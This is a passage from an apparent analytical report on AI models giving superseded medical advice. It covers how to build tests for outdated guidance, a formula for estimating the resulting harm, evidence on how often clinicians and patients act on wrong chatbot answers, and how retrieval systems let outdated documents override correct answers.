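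The models showed the same imbalance. Rayeed and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about these facts to test five versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on a drug's uses rose by 18.3 points from the smallest version to the largest, but accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points and stayed close to guessing. The gap also appeared in two other model families. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result may not apply to leading models in 2026.

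A model may be especially likely to miss a warning that is also recent. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, which found that more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated a year after an FDA safety warning. A warning issued shortly before a model's cutoff would then appear in few places, sometimes only in the drug's label, while hundreds of pages still describe the drug without it. Nobody has tested for this combined effect directly, but the possibility is a good reason to include many recent warnings and contraindications in a test.

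### Building a test

An operator needs a list of changes in medical advice that matter to its users. The published lists of reversed practices and the FDA's database of label changes are good starting points. Each entry should record the old advice, the new advice, the body that changed it, the date and the country. Recording what could happen to a patient who followed the old advice also helps, because a test made up mostly of trivial changes would be a poor measure of harm.

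For every changed recommendation, the list should include an unchanged one from the same field. Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 unchanged questions correctly and 71 of 100 changed ones, and 20 of its 29 errors on the changed ones repeat the old advice. The results on the unchanged questions suggest that about eight of the 29 errors come from general weakness, so most of the other 21 probably come from outdated knowledge. Without the unchanged questions, the operator could not tell an outdated model from one that is bad at medicine, as with the COVID-19 test.

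The test questions should sound like the ones users ask. A patient doesn't write "according to the 2024 guideline", so naming the year gives the model a hint it won't get in real use. Naming the old treatment is also a hint. "Is pentoxifylline any good for severe alcoholic hepatitis?" tests the model's judgement of one drug, while "Which drugs help with severe alcoholic hepatitis?" shows whether the model brings up the superseded drug unprompted. Both are worth asking, because only some patients will have heard of the old treatment.

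The test should run on the deployed system, with the same model version and instructions that users will get. For a closed-book test, the operator turns off search and access to any document collection. Researchers usually set a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random, to zero so that it repeats the same answer. Anthropic removed this setting for all models in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so testers using that version have to ask each question several times and record how often the old advice appears. A model that gives superseded advice in one answer out of five has an 80% chance of passing if the question is asked only once.

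Two markers can independently sort each answer into one of four groups: current advice, superseded advice, both presented as valid, or neither. Answers that present both need their own group because a user may follow either piece of advice. The markers should be clinicians who don't know which model wrote the answer. If a language model does the marking, clinicians should check a random sample of its decisions.

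The number of questions limits how precise the result can be. If a model gives superseded advice on 15% of 200 questions, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. With 50 questions the range would be about 5% to 25%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Even if a model makes no errors on 100 questions, its true rate could be as high as 3%.

### Ways the test can mislead

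All three published tests used language models to write their questions, because a model can write hundreds in an afternoon. Mistakes in the answer key then look like mistakes by the model being tested. Before MedChangeQA was corrected by hand, two annotators checked 100 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts from the larger collection and found eight wrong. That 8% error rate is more than half of GPT-5's 15% share of outdated answers on TempoMed-Bench, so a clinician should read every question before it is used for scoring.

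Some "outdated" options are only less precise than the new ones. In a TempoMed-Bench question on radiotherapy checklists, the current option is a detailed electronic checklist with automatic safety locks, alerts and regular updates, and the outdated option is a basic electronic checklist that a department tests first. A model that chose the older option would harm nobody. The Korean obesity questions are much better because the old and new answers contradict each other. A woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver is not obese under the 2022 guideline but is obese under the 2024 one.

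The newer option in the checklist question is also longer and more thorough, so a good guesser could choose it without having read either guideline. Guan and colleagues kept the patient and the options the same but changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, which made the older advice correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 37.7%. They suggest that training may lead models to forget older guidelines. Another possibility is that the newer options look better whatever year the question names, which would make the models seem more up to date than they are. Asking the same questions without any options would help show which explanation is right.

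Multiple-choice questions can also hide the problem, because a model might recognise the current advice in a list of five options and still give the old advice when a patient asks an open question. Tests that use invented old advice can overstate the problem. Wu and colleagues built 4,290 scenarios from simulated guideline changes and found that seven models had trouble rejecting the outdated recommendations. Because the researchers wrote the old versions, a model that accepts one may be agreeing with a plausible sentence rather than repeating something it learned in training. Testing with real superseded recommendations, copied from the old document with its date, avoids this.

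A test also goes out of date. The Cochrane reviews behind MedChangeQA were collected in January 2024, so some of its "latest" verdicts may have changed since. Published test questions can also end up in the training text of later models, which would then score well on them without being more current in general. Operators should keep their own questions private, review the answer key before each use, and add questions about changes from the months after the model's cutoff. A closed-book model should get most of these newer questions wrong. If it gets them right, the questions probably hint at the answers, or search is still on.

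## Turning rates of change into an estimate of harm

A test can show that a model gives superseded advice on 15% of changed recommendations, but not how many people that advice hurts. That number also depends on how many users ask about something that has changed, how dangerous the old advice is, and how many people act on it before a doctor or pharmacist corrects it. An operator can estimate the harm by multiplying these figures together. The data on how fast medicine changes are reasonably good, but the data on how dangerous old advice is and what people do with it are much weaker.

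### The formula

The operator starts by sorting users' questions into classes that change at different speeds, such as established treatments, new drugs and fast-moving topics. Each class needs five numbers:

- *q*, the class's share of all questions
- *C*, the chance that the advice has changed since the knowledge cutoff
- *m*, the chance that the model gives the old advice when it has changed
- *h*, the chance that following the old advice harms the person
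- *f*, the chance that someone follows the old advice and nobody catches the mistake

*C* = 1 − e^(−*ra*), where *r* is the revision rate, *a* is the knowledge age in years, and e is about 2.718. The expected number of people harmed per question by changes after the cutoff is *q* × *C* × *m* × *f* × *h*.

A model also gives old advice on some changes that came before its cutoff, because the older text outweighs the newer. This requires a second term. Let *B* be the chance that the advice changed during some period before the cutoff, and *m′* the chance that the model still gives the earlier version. The full estimate for one class is then:

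*q* × [*C* × *m* + (1 − *C*) × *B* × *m′*] × *f* × *h*

The factor (1 − *C*) prevents double counting when advice changed both before and after the cutoff. Adding up the classes gives the total.

Each chance should apply to the cases left by the previous ones. For example, *f* should describe people who received superseded advice, not chatbot users in general. Newspapers and medical societies publicise the most dangerous reversals. If doctors, patients and models are all therefore more likely to know about those, multiplying averages will overstate the harm.

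### From a survival figure to a yearly rate

Studies usually report a median survival or the share of recommendations still valid after some years. If a share *S* remains after *t* years, the yearly rate is −ln(*S*)/*t*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a median survival of *T* years, the rate is 0.693/*T*. The hospital list that kept 81 of its 100 recommendations after two years has a rate of −ln(0.81)/2, or 0.105. The rate is slightly higher than the list's 10% annual loss because the formula treats the loss as continuous through the year.

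In the Spanish guidelines, 77.8% of recommendations were still valid after four years, which gives a rate of 0.063 a year. For a model with a knowledge age of 18 months, *C* is 1 − e^(−0.063 × 1.5), or about 9%. If we count only the one recommendation out of 113 that changed direction, the rate falls to 0.0022 and *C* to about 0.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of change.

| What changes | Published figure | Yearly rate | Changed within 18 months |
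|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline recommendation, any decisive new study | 77.8% valid after 4 years | 0.063 | 9% |
| Guideline recommendation, change of direction | 1 of 113 in about 4 years | 0.0022 | 0.3% |
| Systematic review, any signal for an update | Median 5.5 years | 0.126 | 17% |
| New drug, boxed warning or safety withdrawal | 0.025 per drug per year | 0.025 | 4% |
| COVID-19 drug recommendation, any revision | Median 335 days | 0.76 | 68% |

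A rate based on a count of changes can overstate *C*, because several changes to one label make the model out of date on only one drug. The safety changes that Fan and colleagues counted for rare-disease drugs work out at about 0.45 per drug per year. At that rate, 49% of the drugs would have a change within 18 months. But 31% of the drugs had no change over a median of 6.7 years, and a rate calculated from that share gives 23%, which is the right figure for *C*.

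### What a constant rate hides

The formula assumes that advice goes out of date at the same speed every year, but the published curves show that the speed changes. In the Spanish study, the rate was 0.083 in the first year and 0.044 in the fourth. A model's training text contains recommendations of all ages, so neither rate fits exactly. Over 18 months, about 12% of them would go out of date at the first-year rate and about 6% at the fourth-year rate.

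For systematic reviews, the main error from assuming a constant rate is in the first year. A median of 5.5 years implies that 12% of reviews would have a signal that they need updating within a year of publication, but *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* found 15%. The predicted and observed figures for two years are close, at 22% and 23%. Multiplying the overall rate by the ratio of 2.7 for cardiovascular reviews gives 0.34 a year, or 40% within 18 months. This is somewhat too high, because the overall rate already includes the cardiovascular reviews.

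A drug's chance of a first serious safety event depends on how long ago it was approved. Based on figures from Downing and colleagues, about 3% of drugs a year had one in the first two and a half years, just over 4% a year from then until the sixth year, and 2% a year after that. These figures include the FDA's safety alerts, so they are higher than the 0.025 in the table. An operator whose users ask mainly about drugs approved three to five years ago should use a higher rate than the average.

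Guideline changes also arrive in batches. Germany's lung cancer guideline, for example, went almost five years between versions. A model whose cutoff fell just before the new version would have been out of date on every changed recommendation within a month or so, while one that had learned the new version could have stayed current for years. A yearly rate therefore works for a broad mix of topics, but for a single guideline it is better to find out when the next edition is due.

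### How often superseded advice is dangerous

Most revisions adjust advice without reversing it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to compare successive versions of clinical guidelines and found 1,709 changed recommendations. Only 75 removed a recommendation and 73 replaced one, together 9% of the total. Another 541 added advice on something the earlier version had not covered. Most of the others altered details such as the dose, the test, the threshold for treatment or which patients qualify.

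A change of detail can still matter. In the same study, two clinicians checked 300 answers from a small model that had been given the updated guideline. They judged that 144 answers left out part of the revision, and that 61 of those (42%) were clinically incorrect. The study oversampled some kinds of revision, so the 42% may not hold for guidelines in general. An incorrect answer doesn't necessarily lead to an injury.

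Even when advice has been fully reversed, most people who follow the old version come to no harm. Tight glucose control caused one extra death for every 38 patients. In the hormone therapy trial, harms exceeded benefits by 20 serious events for every 10,000 women treated for a year, or one for every 500. For GLP-1 drugs and the eye condition NAION, the figure is about one in 38,000, if the effect is real. The value of *h* can therefore differ a thousandfold between two pieces of superseded advice.

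### Studies that grade the harm of chatbot answers

Several studies have estimated how often a model's medical answers could hurt someone, but none separates outdated advice from other mistakes. Their figures still give an upper limit on the harm from outdated advice, which is part of the total.

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Only one physician read each answer. Separately from the unsafe rating, the researchers grouped false, outdated and otherwise problematic content into one category, so their results can't show how much of it was outdated. These chatbots are no longer current, and the dangerous answers the researchers describe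 are mostly lapses in basic safety, such as suggesting water for young infants.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a harder test from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Panels of three physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases by how much harm taking or omitting each one would do to the patient. The team compared 20 recent models and four clinical search tools, whose answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. For a system that recommended nothing, the figure would have been 37%. The scoring was strict, because it often treated an action as omitted when an answer implied it but didn't state it.

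More than 80% of the severe errors in that test were omissions. Outdated knowledge can also cause omissions. A model that has not learned a new boxed warning, or one of the 541 added recommendations, will usually give an answer in which every sentence is true but something important is missing. An operator who checks answers only for outdated statements will therefore underestimate *m*.

Real conversations show a similar level of risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses 15,555 health conversations shared by consenting ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of them high-risk, depending on the country. For questions about managing a condition, the range was 40% to 48%. One of the researchers checked 128 of the flagged conversations and found a specific fault in each, but no clinician graded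 the answers and nobody knows what happened to the users.

The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. If outdated knowledge had caused most of the risk, the newer models, with their later cutoffs, should have done better. People may have changed what they asked over those three years, but the comparison suggests that most unsafe answers had other causes. In the 128 conversations, the most common problems were incorrect or harmful advice and a failure to refer the user to a professional.

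The study also shows that *h* depends on who is asking. When the judge could see what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it re-rated about a quarter of the low-risk conversations as high-risk. Old advice about potassium or fasting might be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with kidney disease.

### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times (64.6%). They kept it in only eight of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw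 no support.

These numbers are small, but worrying for outdated advice in particular. A doctor can expose an invented citation by checking it, but a superseded guideline is a real document that supports the old recommendation, so checking it can reinforce the mistake unless the doctor also notices the date.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with Chanda and colleagues' because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted the same way, Chanda and colleagues' result would be 23 of 736, or 3%. The value of *f* for clinicians should come from cases where the advice was wrong, which gives 35% overall and 65% when a citation seemed to support the advice.

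Trust built by earlier correct answers can make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right reading 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A model with outdated knowledge is a little like this system, since it is right on most questions and wrong on the few whose answers have changed.

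Community health workers may be more exposed than doctors. In one part of *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), the workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. In another part of the study, they were much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the tool's design and the task matter.

Doctors also ignore good advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, part of the NOHARM work, doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better management plans than those without, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had made. We should not assume that *f* is close to 100% in a clinic.

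### How often patients follow wrong advice

For patients, the only data come from surveys. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 81% of users took some action after asking an AI about health, and that 18% of those changed how they used their medication. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of those who had asked about physical health did not follow up with a professional. Multiplying 18% by 42% gives a rough guess that about 8% of users who act on an AI's answer change a treatment and have no professional to correct them. This assumes that the two are unrelated, but people who change a medicine without asking may also be the least likely to see a doctor.

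The 8% is a share of people, and someone who asks 20 questions may change a medicine after only one of them, so the rate per question is probably lower. But a follow-up visit doesn't guarantee a correction. In the experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), physicians reported that adherence to their advice was 5.7 percentage points lower among patients given access to a medical chatbot than among those without it.

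Lack of trust does not protect users much either. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) found that only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, yet many users acted on it. In the same survey, 46% of recent users had asked about the side effects of a medicine, so outdated labels could affect many people.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless participants learned the correct answers afterwards. People who receive out-of-date medical advice rarely get such feedback, even when they miss out on a better treatment because of it.

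### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot without search, its model has a knowledge age of 18 months, and users ask it a million treatment questions. The company wants to know how many people its outdated advice will seriously harm. It counts only reversals and serious safety changes, because the published figures for *h* come from such changes.

| Input | Established treatments | New drugs | Fast-moving topic | Source |
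|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions (*q*) | 90% | 8% | 2% | Invented |
| Serious changes per year (*r*) | 0.0022 | 0.025 | 0.030 | Published, except the last, which is partly invented |
| Changed since the cutoff (*C*) | 0.33% | 3.7% | 4.4% | Calculated |
| Years before the cutoff to include | 10 | 3 | 3 | Invented |
| Changed in those years (*B*) | 2.2% | 7.2% | 8.7% | Calculated |
| Old advice given, change after cutoff (*m*) | 80% | 80% | 80% | Invented |
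| Old advice given, change before cutoff (*m′*) | 15% | 15% | 15% | GPT-5's score on changed guidelines |
| Followed and not caught (*f*) | 10% | 10% | 10% | Invented, close to the survey figures |
| Harmed if followed (*h*) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | Invented for all three, borrowed from the hormone trial |
| **Answers with dangerous old advice** | 5,350 | 3,190 | 960 | Calculated |
| **People seriously harmed** | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Calculated |

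The example's rate for the fast-moving topic starts from the figure of 0.76 for COVID-19 drug recommendations. That figure includes every revision, even trivial ones, so the example multiplies it by 1 in 25, the share of outdated Spanish recommendations that had changed direction. Nobody knows whether that share holds for a new disease.

Of the 900,000 questions about established treatments, about 3,000 concern advice that has reversed since the cutoff, and the model gives the old advice on 80% of these, or 2,400. About 19,700 more concern advice that reversed in the ten years before the cutoff. The model has learned most of those changes but still gives the old advice on 15%, which adds 2,950 answers. One in ten of these 5,350 outdated answers leads someone to act on it without being corrected. That is 535 people, of whom one in 500, or about one person, is seriously harmed.

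In total, about 9,500 answers contain dangerous old advice and about two people are seriously harmed. Those answers are just under 1% of the total, well below the 5% to 13.5% that physicians judged unsafe in 2024, so the estimate at least passes that check. New drugs account for only 8% of the questions but about a third of the harm. More than half of the old answers on established treatments concern changes that came before the model's cutoff, so switching to a model with a later cutoff would remove less of the harm than the company might expect.

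It is easy to make the mistake of combining a rate and a danger that belong to different kinds of change. If the company used the 9% of guideline recommendations that any decisive new study overtakes, but kept 1 in 500 as the danger, its estimate of the people harmed by changes to established treatments after the cutoff would rise from 0.5 to about 13. It would be treating every adjusted dose or rewritten threshold as if it were as dangerous as the hormone therapy reversal.

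### Which input moves the result most

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay fixed. The ranges are judgements, though most of their endpoints come from the studies above.

| Input changed | Low and high values | People seriously harmed per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed if followed | 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 38 | 0.03 to 25 |
| Followed and not caught | 2% to 65% | 0.4 to 12 |
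| Reversal rate for established treatments | 0 to 0.013 a year | 0.8 to 7 |
| Old advice given, change before cutoff | 5% to 40% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Knowledge age | 0 to 3 years | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Old advice given, change after cutoff | 40% to 100% | 1.4 to 2.2 |

The estimate of harm depends far more on how dangerous the old advice is than on anything else. That danger varies by a factor of a thousand, while increasing the age of the model's knowledge from zero to three years raises the harm less than fourfold. The reversal rate for established treatments is uncertain because it is based on a single reversed recommendation in a sample of 113, and the true share reversed over four years could be as high as 5%.

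If a chatbot answered 30 million treatment questions a week without searching, the example would imply that about 57 people were seriously harmed each week. With the extreme values of *h*, the estimate ranges from fewer than one to 750. A single published total for harm from outdated advice would therefore mean very little without its inputs.

An operator can narrow the range a great deal by estimating *h* separately for each change that could kill or permanently injure someone, rather than using one average for a whole class. Staff can list these changes and base each estimate on the trial or safety review behind the change. A list of fifty might take a pharmacist a few weeks. The operator can then count how many users ask about each change and test the model on those questions. A rough figure is good enough for everything else, because the harm per answer is small.

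Measuring *f* is harder, but with users' consent, an operator could ask a sample of them a week later what they did. In a clinical tool, the operator could compare the advice with the prescription that followed.

### Documented injuries

There seems to be no published case of a patient's injury being traced to outdated advice from a model. The best-known injury after chatbot advice has a different cause. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) reports that a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt, then took sodium bromide for three months and developed bromide poisoning. Bromide poisoning was common in the early twentieth century, but replacing salt with bromide was not dietary advice that doctors later withdrew. According to Newser's *He Went to ChatGPT for Health Advice, Ended Up Psychotic* (2025), the doctors who described the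 case never saw his conversations. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride, though probably for cleaning.

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over another injury. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, he says he relied on ChatGPT's advice, put off seeking care and stayed largely immobile, and then had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations. As reported, his complaint is about bad advice and delayed care, not advice that used to be correct.

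The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare. To prove a case, an investigator would need the conversation, the model version, the date and the recommendation in force that day. Most injuries would also be hard to distinguish from those that would have happened anyway. If outdated advice about hormones caused 20 extra heart attacks, strokes and cancers among 10,000 women, no doctor could say which women would otherwise have stayed well. Researchers found the effect of the treatment only by randomly assigning thousands of women to take it or not. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects to find problems like this, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that nothing comparable exists for advice from language models.

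### Comparison with out-of-date doctors

The estimate so far counts every harmful answer as extra harm, but a patient who gets out-of-date advice from a model might have received the same advice from a doctor. The harm the model adds is the estimate for the model minus the same estimate for whatever the patient would otherwise have done.

Doctors also fall behind as medical advice changes. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge, adherence to standards and patient outcomes. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice performed worse on every measure. Only two found that they performed better on some or all measures. The evaluations predate today's online references, and they compared doctors of different ages at one time, so differences in training could explain part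 of the gap. They also don't measure how often a doctor repeats a specific superseded recommendation, which the formula would need.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found that the studies behind the often-cited 17-year delay between research and practice measured it between different start and end points. Much of the delay comes before any guideline recommends the treatment, so a doctor who is "17 years behind" by this measure could be up to date with current guidelines.

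How much harm a model adds also depends on where it is used. A model trained on the old glucose guidelines could have misled intensive care doctors in Australia and New Zealand, who never adopted tight control, but elsewhere its advice would only have matched the practice of doctors who had.

Models now compare well with doctors on the overall quality of medical advice. In the NOHARM study, physicians with AI assistance still scored below the leading models working alone. But that test measures the overall quality of a plan, and a model could beat a doctor on it while doing worse on the few questions where the advice had recently changed. Nobody seems to have tested doctors and a current model on the same set of superseded recommendations. That experiment would take fairly little work, since the test questions already exist, and it would show how the two compare on outdated advice.

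Two differences would remain even if doctors and models gave old advice equally often. First, different doctors fall behind on different things, so a second opinion often helps. A million people who ask the same frozen model about the same drug are likely to get the same outdated answer, and asking again won't reveal the mistake. However, one correction to the model can fix the answer for all of them. Second, some users have no doctor to consult. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who asked a chatbot about health gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, a five-year-old recommendation may still be an improvement.

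## Giving the model current sources to read

The worked example assumed a chatbot that answers from its weights alone. Retrieval lets an operator change the advice without changing the model. Once someone replaces a document in the collection, every later user who asks about that subject can get the new answer. But outdated advice can still get through at each step, and an outdated document can cause an error the model would not have made without it.

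### From question to answer

Suppose a patient asks in December 2026 whether Wegovy carries a warning about suicidal thoughts. Either a fixed rule or the model itself first decides whether to search. If the system searches, it looks through documents cut into short passages. A common method turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things have embeddings that are close together, so the search returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A second program, the re-ranker, compares each of these passages with the question and sorts them by relevance. The model then reads the top few and writes its answer.

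| Step | How superseded advice gets through | What could happen with the Wegovy question |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | No search takes place | The model repeats the warning from its training text |
| Finding | The collection lacks the current version, or the search misses it | The search returns only the 2025 label |
| Ranking | The old version comes out on top | A long 2024 article outranks the FDA's short notice |
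| Reading | Old and new versions arrive together, and nothing shows which one applies | The model reads both labels and uses the old one |
| Answering | The model reads the new version but keeps some of the old advice | The answer mentions the change, then tells people with past depression to avoid the drug |

### Deciding whether to search

Retrieving text for every question can make a model's answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged each step of a typical medical retrieval system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. They judged 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. The researchers also tested newer models. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, by 2.6 points on 2,374 questions from five standard medical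 tests and by 5.0 points on clinical cases published in *JAMA*. The likely explanation is that a strong model already knows most of what these tests cover, so the passages add little and irrelevant ones mislead it.

As Kim and colleagues point out, these tests rarely include recently updated guidelines. Retrieval should help most with those. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals of official advice, 87 of them medical. Without documents, the 12 models they tested got nearly all of the long-settled medical reversals right but did worse on recent ones. GPT-4o got 76% of the recent ones right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. Harder questions could explain some of that gap, but the pattern suggests that searching helps most where advice has changed recently.

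A model that decides when to search cannot easily spot questions where the advice changed after its cutoff, because nothing in its weights marks them as needing a search. It makes sense to have a fixed rule that always triggers a search for drug safety, doses and choice of treatment, and to let the model decide for other questions. The operator can test the rule by asking about advice that has changed and counting in the logs how often a search ran.

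### Finding the current version

In Kim and colleagues' expert review, only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question contained anything needed to answer it. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, which a small Llama model used in its answer.

A failed search can also remove correct information from an answer. When the search missed an essential fact, GPT-4o included that fact 56.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% without retrieval. The small Llama model dropped from 46.7% to 39.4%. The models apparently relied on the retrieved passages and left out facts they would otherwise have included. If the same happens with drug labels, a search that finds an old label and misses the new one could suppress a warning the model learned in training.

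Ordinary similarity search is particularly bad at telling versions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so the search does not favor the newer one. A guideline that changes a dose or an age limit creates the same problem. The paper cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, which records how documents replace one another and answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

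Sometimes the search finds the right guideline but not the part that matters. Guan and colleagues print the search record for a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The model found the correct Spanish guideline, but the tool returned only the abstract, which has no follow-up schedule. The researchers blame the model's wrong answer mainly on conflicts with other web pages in the search results. The record also fits the simpler explanation that the model never saw the recommendation. An operator should check that the collection holds full texts and not just abstracts.

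Better searching helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues had the model reason through the question first and use that reasoning to search, then removed irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgements. All nine models they tested scored higher with this method than with conventional retrieval, by 0.4 to 4.5 points on the standard tests. GPT-5.4 still scored one point lower than with no retrieval, though that difference could be due to chance.

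The method can miss important evidence when the model bases its search on a wrong first guess. In one child's case, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection, so it searched for that and missed the evidence for the real diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A model that plans its search from outdated knowledge could similarly look up a drug's dose without retrieving the evidence that doctors have stopped using it.

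### Ranking the new version above the old one

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that re-rankers tend to prefer older, fuller documents. It tests them on changing facts in Wikipedia, such as who coaches a football team. Each of its 7,316 questions comes with one passage that gives the current answer and 50 that are outdated or cover something else. On questions that explicitly asked for the latest information, 19 re-rankers scored between 24 and 66, where 100 would mean always ranking the current passage first. Between 85% and 96% of the passages they wrongly ranked above it were outdated. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with, but the low scores are a problem in any case. In medicine, an old guideline that other articles have discussed for years could easily rank above a two-paragraph safety notice.

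Favouring newer documents can help with facts that change but make results worse for facts that don't. An and colleagues tested a method that adds a strong preference for recent passages. Compared with an ordinary re-ranker, it raised the score on changing facts from 62 to 78 but cut the score on stable facts from 61 to 40. Giving the same re-ranker carefully tuned instructions worked better, scoring 79 on changing facts and 59 on stable ones.

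Filtering sources by date is even cruder. In tests reported in *NuggetIndex* (2026), date filters made the retrieved facts more current but lost much of the relevant material, and a version that kept only the latest snapshot found none of the facts it needed. A medical collection that dropped everything more than two years old would lose the still-sound 2001 review behind today's rehydration solution.

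Dates can also mislead re-rankers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, cites evidence that re-rankers built on language models promote documents just because they have a newer date. A clinic's web page that updates its date automatically could outrank the guideline it misquotes. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that date-aware re-ranking works only if the search has already found the right version, and that many documents don't state when they took effect. Drug labels and formal guidelines usually do have dates, so an operator who sticks to those sources avoids many of these problems.

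### One outdated document

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often a single outdated document leads a model to abandon a correct answer. For each reversal, they took one official source for the old advice and one for the new. They then repeated the questions a model had answered correctly on its own, this time giving it the outdated document. Even with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time. Telling the models to follow the document raised those rates to 66% and 75%. The models did worst on medicine among the four fields tested, which also included law, software and online platform rules. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers.

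Outdated documents misled stronger models too. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. The open models followed the up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use documents, but they didn't check whether a document still applied.

These rates are close to a worst case, because each model was given one document and nothing that contradicted it. This does happen in practice, for example when a collection holds only the 2022 edition of a guideline revised in 2024. Operators also often tell models to answer strictly from the supplied documents, to stop them from making things up. That instruction is sensible if the collection is current, but otherwise it makes the models repeat the collection's errors.

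### Dates and expiry labels

Adding a date to each document isn't enough. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old advice lapsed. They gave four models each old document twice, once with a question date when the advice was still valid and once with a later date. The models should have followed the document only the first time, but changing the date alone made little difference.

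The researchers then added a sentence or a small table showing when the advice had stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B gave the right answer on both dates for all 50 reversals. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The smaller versions of both models improved less. The larger models could evidently apply a written expiry date, but they could not work it out from the date of publication.

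An experiment outside medicine gave a similar result when models saw old and new text together. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested five models on 59 passages of European Union law that officials had corrected after publication. The models saw the original and corrected wording of each passage and had to choose the one that applies. They chose correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model, with seven billion parameters, did so 65% of the time.

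Gracia co-founded a company that sells knowledge-management tools, and a single AI model did most of the checking. But the result agrees with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who worked independently and included medical cases in their test. Both tests were easy for the models because the label nearly reveals the answer. The operator has the hard job of noticing that a recommendation has lapsed and recording it.

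Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker that can do some of this work automatically by weighing relevance, date and signs that a newer document has replaced an older one. It reduced the rate at which outdated documents overturned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but only when the dates were accurate. That gain is useful but small compared with the near-perfect results with written expiry dates.

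### Using the new recommendation in full

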